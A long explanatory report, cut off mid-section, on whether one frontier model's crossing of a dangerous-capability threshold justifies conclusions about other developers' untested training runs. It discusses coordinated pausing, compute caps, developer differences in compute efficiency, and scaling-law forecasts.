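# Inferring other developers' model capabilities when one frontier model crosses a danger threshold

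## What does it mean to infer one model's capabilities from another's?

Inferring one AI model's capabilities from another's means using one model's test results to estimate what a different, untested model can do. This matters for AI governance because some proposals would halt the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, once a single model is found to have a dangerous capability. Such a halt might apply only to the developer of that model. If it also applies to other developers, its justification must rest partly on a judgement about models that nobody has tested.

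Suppose developer A tests a finished model and finds that it can give someone with an undergraduate science degree substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developer B is halfway through a training run of about the same size, and developer C completed one last week but has tested nothing. A's model has crossed a danger threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model could contribute to severe harm. If a rule attaches consequences to that finding, the finding is a trigger. B and C have untested runs, a term that covers both finished and unfinished runs. A developer-specific halt would stop only A, while a scale-wide halt would stop every run above a given size, regardless of developer.

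### Training compute

The size of a run here means its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, the formula C ≈ 6PD gives a usable estimate, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a list of published models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these P is the number of active parameters.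 Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but activates only 13 billion, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

Most of this compute usually goes into pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for the better ones. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter for each token the model generates: two to produce the token, two to score it with a reference copy of the model, and six to update the parameters. Pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token.

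Outsiders often can't use the formula because many developers publish neither parameter counts nor token counts. Another method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used, known as utilisation. Utilisation is easy to get wrong. In *Thomson* (2026), which documents the training of a model series of that name, the compute estimate based on utilisation measured on a smaller model was 2.2 times the estimate that assumed a flat 30 percent. Anyone who claims that two runs used equal compute should expect errors of about that size unless both developers disclose their records.

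Two runs have matched compute when they use about the same amount, but they can still differ in other ways. By *UberWeb*'s figures, SmolLM3-3B and LFM-2.5-1.2B each took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but SmolLM3-3B has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, while LFM-2.5-1.2B has 1.17 billion and was trained on 28 trillion. You also can't tell from the compute figure what the tokens contained or what post-training added.

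### What a crossing asserts

Developers cannot cause the harm in order to test for it, so dangerous-capability tests rely on proxies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, gave it tasks in which it tried to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and tested it on a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge.

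Scores on such tests depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show its full ability. Testers may let the model reason at length, give it tools, or take the best of many attempts. Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy built on danger thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A year later, it conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so a high score is better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that the model lacks it.

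The thresholds also differ between companies. METR counted twelve developers that had published safety policies by December 2025, of which nine defined capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. For biological weapons, a model meets OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Google DeepMind's corresponding level if it raises expected harm over a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, a definition that includes no dated baseline. So when A says its model has crossed a threshold, it means that this model, with this elicitation, did well enough on these proxies for A to judge that it met A's definition. B could build an equally capable model and reach a different verdict under its own policy.

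Developers have also treated a model as if it had crossed a threshold when they could not rule this out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and might remove them later. It based the decision partly on its finding that Opus 4 clearly beat its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. By August 2025, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four developers had conceded that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

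The possibility that a model has a dangerous capability is a reasonable basis for its developer to add safeguards, but a poor basis for conclusions about another developer's model. If A has only failed to rule the capability out, its result shows at most that B's model might have it too. That was already true, since nobody can rule out much about a large model that nobody has tested. A rule that halts runs whenever the capability cannot be ruled out could therefore stop B's run without A's result. A's result provides some evidence about B's model when it demonstrates that A's model crossed the threshold. How certain a regulator should then be before stopping B is a separate question.

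The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Three questions about an untested run

People who ask whether B "has it too" may have any of three questions in mind.

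The narrowest question is whether B's model has the capability now. B could answer it by testing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training. Inference from A's model is a substitute for a test that B has not run or whose results B will not share. Even a test would be imperfect, because a checkpoint that has had no post-training may perform well below what it could after a few more weeks of work.

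One can also ask whether B's model will have the capability when training ends. Nobody can test this yet, because the finished model does not exist. Developers find such forecasts hard even for their own models, with full access to the training data and every intermediate result. Anthropic's early policy called for evaluations that left room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a threshold. The company's 2024 review reported that in one domain the tests had not been designed to establish this margin, and that Anthropic could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques.

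The broadest question is whether B could soon produce a model with the capability if allowed to continue. This question is about the developer, including its chips, data, staff and methods. The answer may be yes even if the current run fails, because B can start another.

A yes to the first question implies a yes to the second, and a yes to the second implies a yes to the third, provided that "soon" extends past the end of the current run and later training doesn't remove the capability. The probabilities therefore can't fall from one question to the next. An observer could consistently give 10, 50 and 80 percent for the same developer on the same day. If one observer gives 10 percent for the first question and another gives 80 percent for the third, their estimates don't conflict.

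Which of these should trigger a halt depends on the harm the halt is meant to prevent. Theft of B's model today is dangerous only if the model already has the capability. A rule meant to prevent the creation of dangerous models has to be based on the model's capabilities at the end of the training run, and a rule meant to stop a race has to be based on the developer's capabilities. OpenAI's framework makes a related distinction between its "High" level, which calls for safeguards against misuse before a model's release, and its "Critical" level, which calls for them during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

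### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a halt that spreads from one developer to others in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed pause proposal. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and publishes no related research.
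3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too pause the development and deployment of similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The inference depends on what counts as a "similar" model. In step 2, A can judge similarity fairly easily because it knows how it built its other models. In step 3, B has to compare its own run with a model whose recipe A keeps secret, and A cannot make the comparison either. Alaga and Schuett name architecture, size, data and compute as possible criteria but do not specify how to measure similarity. Two models can match on one criterion and differ on others. SmolLM3-3B and LFM-2.5-1.2B match on compute, but SmolLM3-3B has more than twice the parameters and LFM-2.5-1.2B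 was trained on more than twice the tokens.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of the scheme under US antitrust law. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract to pause, each hire the same auditor, or obey a legal requirement to pause. The auditor version is the most relevant to the problem of similarity. A single auditor would run dangerous-capability evaluations on every frontier model the participants develop, so it alone would have evidence from both A and B, and it could often test B's model directly instead of inferring its capabilities from A's. Felstead warns that a court might still consider this arrangement a restraint of trade, since one firm's failed evaluation would suppress another firm's output. A legal requirement to pause would remove that difficulty.

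In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* endorsed having the option of a verified pause among developers at or near the frontier. It said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pause triggered by one model's test result must also specify which developers it covers.

### Fixed caps on compute

Under a cap on training compute, nobody needs to know what A's model did, because the rules for B's run depend on how much compute it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, including any further training of models that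 predate the treaty. The idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft modelled in part on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they use compute because they think no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. The resulting rule is blunt. It would prohibit training even a model as small as Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, objects that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities while giving evaluators too many large, harmless ones to test. It recommends compute only as a first filter. A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive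 over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so after one year a training run at the cap could reach capabilities that had required three times as much compute. Their treaty restricts research on algorithms for that reason.

The draft still relies on some inference between models. It starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP partly because models of that scale have so far appeared innocuous. This judges future models by past ones, though it draws on many models rather than a single trigger. Another clause, closer to coordinated pausing, lets the treaty's technical body pause a training run or a "class of training runs" if monitoring of that run reveals worrisome capabilities. None of the draft's twenty definitions covers this phrase, so an official who used the power would again face Alaga and Schuett's problem of similarity.

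### The steps of the inference

The argument that B's model crosses the danger threshold, as A's did, has four steps. First, B uses about as much training compute as A did. Second, B uses that compute about as efficiently. Third, B's model therefore reaches about the same general capability as A's. Fourth, a model with that general capability also has the dangerous capability.

The first step can be checked against records, and it fails most clearly when a training run is unfinished. B is halfway through its run, so it is expected to match the compute but has not yet done so. That may be enough to forecast B's capabilities at the end of the run, but not to make a claim about today's checkpoint.

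The second concerns compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It is often stated as a multiple of another developer's efficiency. If B is half as efficient as A and trains with the same compute, B reaches only the capability A would have reached with half as much. Halfway through its run, B is where A was a quarter of the way through. Better data, architecture or training methods can shift the multiple either way, and the measured differences between developers are large enough to matter.

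Models with similar compute and release dates have similar general capability on average, but a particular model can be more or less capable than its compute and release date suggest. Part of this gap is a developer effect, which depends on who trained the model, and B's earlier models give some evidence of how large it is. The rest is a model effect, which is specific to the individual model and can't be predicted from B's earlier models. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with the same basic recipe. Evidence from a family is easier to interpret because the recipe stays fixed, but A's family reflects A's recipe, which may differ from B's.

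The last step is to infer a specific ability from general ability. B may have removed virology papers from its training data, or focused its post-training on customer service while A focused on laboratory work. B may equally have trained more on virology or laboratory work than A did.

If each step held with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, all four would hold with probability 0.9^4, or about 0.66. The probability that B's model is dangerous would be at least that high, because the model could be dangerous even if one of the steps failed. For example, a more efficient developer could cross the threshold with less compute than A used, and a model with weaker general ability could still be strong in biology.

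## How much do developers differ in what they get from the same compute?

If A and B use the same amount of compute, B's model should be about as capable as A's only if the two developers are about equally compute-efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much developers differ in compute efficiency, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they had a training compute figure and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law, physics and economics. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

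### The regression

Mertens and colleagues fitted one equation to all the models:

Y = β0 + β log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

Y is the log-odds of the score, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the adjusted score as a fraction. Log-odds suit the data because they keep rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, even as scores flatten near 100 percent. C is training compute, calculated as 6PD. δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in and captures progress that reached all developers. ν is the developer effect. Ten major developers have one each, and the others fall into three groups by size. The remainder, ε, is the model effect.

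The slope β was 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50 percent to 69 percent.

You can restate any of the other terms as a multiple of compute. An effect of size e does as much for the score as multiplying compute by M when β log10(M × C) = β log10(C) + e, which gives

M = 10^(e/β)

DeepSeek's effect, for example, is 0.282 relative to small developers. Dividing by the slope, 0.789, gives 0.357, so a small developer would need 10^0.357, or 2.3, times DeepSeek's compute to reach the same score, other things being equal. These multiples are very sensitive to errors in the slope, because it is in the denominator of an exponent. If the true slope were twice the estimate, every multiple would shrink to its square root, and a 60-fold advantage would become about 8-fold.

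### Developer and model effects

Converted in this way, the published effects give the following multiples. "Large models" are those of the ten major developers with above-median training compute.

| Developer | All models, against small developers | All models, against Meta | Large models, against Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
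| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.8 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2.2 | 31 |
| xAI | 13 | 2.8 | 52 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Nvidia | 61 | 13 | 0.00005 |

Across all models, the multiples range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. DeepSeek's low figure seems partly due to an accounting error. The study lists DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6PD gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The model activates only 37 billion parameters per token, so the true figure was about 18 times smaller, and DeepSeek got proportionally more from its compute on that model. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are almost as large as the estimated effects, so this sample is not enough to show that the three are more efficient than small developers.

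Models from the same developer differ in compute efficiency about as much as developers do. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of model effects uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after the regression has accounted for compute, period and developer. If these effects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they alone would make half of all pairs of models differ by more than a factor of four. On MATH Level 5, a benchmark of hard competition problems, the gap between those percentiles is 186-fold, and half of all pairs would differ by more than a factor of seven. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers worked specifically on mathematics. A developer's models could likewise be unusually good or bad at the skills behind a dangerous capability.

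Part of this spread comes from post-training. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of others, and 211 base models account for 770 entries on the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data. A fine-tuned version is usually listed with its base model's compute, so two versions of one pretraining run can have different model effects. This is a reason to include the spread when estimating the capabilities of an untested run, because nobody outside B knows what post-training B will add.

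### Compute's share of frontier performance

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This figure concerns growth in the top score over time, so it does not imply that two developers with equal compute will end up with nearly equal models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent while compute rose from 10^23.9 to an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, a factor of about 5,000. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. Compute contributed the most because it changed far more than the other factors.

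Now take two runs with the same compute and release period. The first three terms of the equation, β0, β log10(C) and δ, are identical for both, so they cancel:

Y(A) − Y(B) = [ν(A) − ν(B)] + [ε(A) − ε(B)]

Compute explains none of the difference in capability between developers' models trained with the same amount of it. Similarly, age explains most of the differences in height among children from two to sixteen, but none of the difference between two children born on the same day.

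The model effect was large even within the frontier comparison. A drop of 1.3 in log-odds lowers the score as much as dividing compute by about 44. GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient model, or the compute estimate for it may be too high. The regression cannot separate these explanations.

Compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores among all 809 models and 45 percent among the 122 from major developers. Among the 61 large models from major developers, compute, period and developer together leave 39 percent of the variation unexplained. Knowing all three for B's run would therefore not be enough to predict its score closely.

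### Large models at matched compute

The 61 large models are the closest match to the case of A and B. For them the slope is 0.467, with a standard error of 0.116, and the developer effects are measured against Nvidia:

- xAI: 2.830 (standard error 0.284)
- OpenAI: 2.726 (0.346)
- Anthropic: 2.612 (0.329)
- Meta: 2.028 (0.183)

xAI's effect exceeds Anthropic's by 0.218. Dividing by 0.467 gives 0.467, and 10^0.467 is 2.9, so the three leading closed developers are within about a factor of three of one another. xAI's effect exceeds Meta's by 0.802, which gives 10^1.717, or 52. The scores behind these multiples are less far apart than the multiples suggest. If a model with xAI's effect scored 80 percent, a model with Anthropic's effect would score 76 percent at the same compute, and one with Meta's effect 64 percent, leaving model effects aside.

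The standard errors allow much wider ranges. If the errors in two developers' effects are independent, the 95 percent interval for xAI's efficiency relative to Anthropic's runs from about 0.04 to about 200. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, since both effects share a baseline and depend on the same slope, which would make the interval narrower. Still, the two effects differ by 0.218 and each has an error of about 0.3, so they do not show which developer is more efficient. The same calculation for xAI relative to Meta gives an interval from 2 to about 1,400, which supports xAI's lead but leaves its size very uncertain. Changing the slope alone by one standard error moves the estimated ratio from 52 to 24 or 190, depending on the direction. The standard errors may also be too small, because Mertens and colleagues clustered them by developer, which tends to understate uncertainty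 when there are as few as ten groups.

The choice of sample matters as much. Across all models, xAI is only 2.8 times as efficient as Meta, and Microsoft is well ahead of xAI. Among large models, xAI is ahead of Microsoft, and Nvidia falls from the most efficient developer to the least, with Meta about 22,000 times more efficient. That figure is not a reliable measure of Nvidia's engineering, because it probably comes from a few large models with low scores for their compute.

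Poor compute data could produce some of this. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues could find only estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.AI. Noise in the compute figures flattens the fitted line, which inflates every multiple. Among large models, the regression implies that shared progress raised efficiency 51-fold over the period, against 7.5-fold in the full sample. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad patterns when they repeated their analysis without the models with estimated compute. This supports the general findings, but it excludes the models needed to compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

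Other evidence contradicts xAI's place at the top. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the research institute MIRI, said that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that puts OpenAI about five times ahead of xAI, whereas the regression puts xAI 1.7 times ahead of OpenAI, though Ho doubts that the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 reflects a real difference in methods.

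Two leading developers could therefore plausibly differ several-fold in compute efficiency, and an outsider would have little basis for saying which is more efficient. A 50-fold difference between large models is possible but poorly supported.

### Where the differences come from

Training data is probably a major source of the difference. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the improvement in recent years to a shift from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic data, chosen for the tasks developers want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Two companies with the same chips can therefore train on very different data. Some of the advantage may be narrow, because data chosen to resemble a benchmark raises the score on that benchmark more than ability elsewhere.

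Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can further reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation, counted this way, helps explain why Nvidia and Microsoft lead among all models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached the study's 15 percent mark with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used by the first model to reach it. Nvidia made it by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs, and the study's figure appears to cover only the retraining. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic data. Distillation helps less at the frontier, where a developer may have no stronger model to learn from, so the 60-fold multiples are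 a poor guide to how A and B might differ.

Differences in architecture are likely to be smaller. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. All the improvements together, including the move from an older architecture called the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7. They took three other estimates from earlier studies, which were a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs (which activate only some parameters on each token), a 1.68-fold gain from better tokenizers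 and a gain of up to 3-fold from data selection. They considered the last two highly uncertain.

Some architectural gains grow with scale. In the same experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 percent of compute at 10^20 FLOP and is four times as efficient at 10^25. If current methods behave like this, B's efficiency on its small models may be a poor guide to its efficiency on a frontier run. The evidence for scale dependence comes from models with under 30 million parameters, so any estimate of the effect at the frontier is an extrapolation.

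Reinforcement learning adds a kind of difference that a compute multiple may not capture. *Scaling laws* for pretraining describe how loss falls as compute grows, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a similar curve to reinforcement learning. This curve is S-shaped and relates the share of tasks a model passes to the compute spent. Its three parameters are the pass rate at which it levels off, how steeply it rises and the compute at its midpoint. A recipe that looks better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. If A's recipe levels off at 80 percent and B's at 60, no amount of extra compute will get B's recipe to 70 percent, so B's disadvantage at that level can't be expressed as a finite compute multiple.

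Developers behave as if their methods give them an advantage worth protecting. When Anthropic reviewed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders can infer from this that Anthropic believes it has such an advantage, but not how large the advantage is.

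### How fast efficiency improves

Some of the difference between developers may come from timing. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and B is t years behind A, then A is g^t times as efficient as B. A six-month lag makes A 1.7 times as efficient if methods improve threefold a year, and 3.2 times as efficient if they improve tenfold. Researchers' estimates of g span a wider range than three to ten.

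In the study by Mertens and colleagues, shared efficiency rose 7.5-fold over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. The growth was uneven, and the regression shows almost no shared progress between the second and third periods because their effects are almost equal.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. They used three of Meta's Llama model families to estimate what compute alone contributes, and attributed the rest of the growth in frontier models to better methods. They left out distilled models. Their estimate of the gain from better methods varied widely with the family used, with a central estimate of 4-fold a year using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1.

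*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead tracks the cost of running open models at a given level of performance, after adjusting for falling hardware prices. This measures efficiency in use, which can improve at a different rate from efficiency in training. MIRI's essay tracks how fast the smallest training compute that has reached each capability level so far falls. This measures how quickly developers catch up, and the rate is high partly because it starts from the first model to reach a level, which may have used more compute than it needed. The commenter on the essay objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 account for most of the result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, which differ by an order of magnitude.

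| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Efficiency in running open models | 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| MIRI | Training compute needed to catch up | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Four estimates pooled | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
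| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

People inside the companies make similar guesses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that put the rate at about fourfold a year.

Most of these figures are affected by a problem that Parker Whitfill describes in his *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Studies of existing models cannot assume that a developer's choice of scale is unrelated to the quality of its methods. For instance, firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms. Whitfill compared the returns to scale in one such study with those from experiments that hold the methods fixed, and his first estimate was that the study had overstated progress about ninefold. Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating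 a separate effect for each major developer, but it can persist within a developer, which may reserve its largest training runs for its best methods.

The rates also provide a rough check on the developer multiples. A threefold gap between Anthropic and xAI equals a year of progress at a threefold annual rate, or about six months at a tenfold rate. The 52-fold gap between xAI and Meta would put Meta 3.6 years behind at the slower rate and 21 months behind at the faster one. Meta released large models throughout the period and could read the same published research as xAI, so a lag of several years is hard to believe. The gap is either smaller than 52-fold or due mostly to something other than timing, such as data.

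### Models since March 2025

The newest models in the study are from March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their data did not include the compute used for that work. When they included these models, they found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reasoning and reinforcement learning, so the study's multiples describe an earlier way of building models.

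Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to a model's rank. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who compared the two by training compute alone would have ranked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, above GPT-5.

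Outsiders also still misjudge how much compute closed developers use. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4.5 in the study by Mertens and colleagues is 40 times that. If an outsider overestimates a developer's compute by a factor of three, the developer will look about a third as efficient as it is, an error as large as the whole estimated spread among xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

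The leading developers' best models remain close in general capability but have different strengths. In September 2026 Epoch AI's index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that used images. Close overall scores don't show that the developers are equally efficient, because the models may have used different amounts of compute. A developer can also be more efficient than another at coding but less efficient at something else.

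In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on a common limit for pretraining loss. Anthropic then published its own curve. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would require developers with more efficient pretraining to stop at less compute. It still wouldn't account for differences in post-training, since two models with the same pretraining loss can get very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

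## Can results from other developers' models predict an untested one?

Two developers with equal compute can produce models of very different ability, so B's compute alone doesn't show whether its model matches A's. It may still be possible to forecast B's score from the scores of many other models, with a realistic margin of error. Several research groups have built such forecasts. Their accuracy depends mainly on what the forecaster knows about the target model, which may be only its compute, its compute and model family, or some of its own test scores.

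### Compute alone

A forecaster who knows only B's compute can look at other models that used about as much and see how high their scores go. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and another 2,400 that they tested themselves. Nearly all were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most had gone through post-training. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers drew a curve that 98 percent of the models at any given compute should score below. They call it a capability boundary, and its formula is

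q = q0 + L / (1 + e^−(u + v log10(C)))

Here q is the boundary score and C is pretraining compute. The curve is S-shaped and never falls as compute grows. Its lowest possible value is q0, L is the height of its rise, and u and v set where the rise happens and how steep it is.

The researchers fitted the curve by minimising a lopsided penalty. Each model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve, while each model below adds 0.02 times its distance, so the best-fitting curve leaves about 2 percent of the models above it. The researchers chose this method over tracing the highest scores because every model family has freak results.

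| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP, percent | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8 | Mostly |
| BBH | Logic and language puzzles | 70.0 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9 | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5 | Yes |
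| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | Yes |

The last column comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and counted how many models from the next period fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two points of the intended 98 percent. The test is lenient, because at 96 percent twice as many models beat the curve as should have, and a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. More impressively, the old curves still lay above the best scores of newly tested models released up to March 2026, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

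For models with 13 billion parameters, the mathematics boundary rose from 3 percent to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in the data, while the MMLU-Pro boundary rose from 15 percent to 52 percent. Some of that rise reflects extra compute, since developers now train models of a given size on far more tokens. But among models released after the leaderboard closed, mathematics scores exceeded the old boundary mostly at the high-compute end, where B's run would be. A boundary for a skill that post-training improves quickly can be badly out of date within a year or two.

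Even an up-to-date boundary shows only what a run of B's size could reach. Suppose B used 10^24 FLOP, where the boundary is a GPQA score of 42. If A's model crossed the danger threshold with a score of 60, B's model very probably scores lower than A's. If A's model crossed with a score of 35, the comparison is less clear. Some models of B's size reach 35, but the boundary doesn't show how many, and B's model could score as low as the 25 percent expected from guessing. You would also need the typical score at that compute, which the same procedure could estimate with 0.5 in place of 0.98.

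Hundreds of users may fine-tune the same base model, and the best few of their versions determine the boundary, whereas B will probably release one or two. But B's staff are likely to be better at post-training than most people who submit models to a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues add that the true boundary could be higher than their estimate if a better recipe is rare in the data or missing from it. The boundary is therefore more useful for judging whether B could soon produce a dangerous model than for judging whether it already has one.

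### Compute and model family

Knowing the model family as well as the compute narrows the forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced a method that needs no new training, because it uses models that already exist. They assume that compute gives a model a few broad capabilities, at a rate that differs between families. Those capabilities then determine the model's score on a particular task, in the same way for every family:

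S = a + b log10(C)

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·S + c))

S is the list of capabilities and y is the task score as a fraction. Each family has its own intercept a and slope b, and each task has its own weights w and constant c. The term w·S is the sum of the capabilities, each multiplied by its weight.

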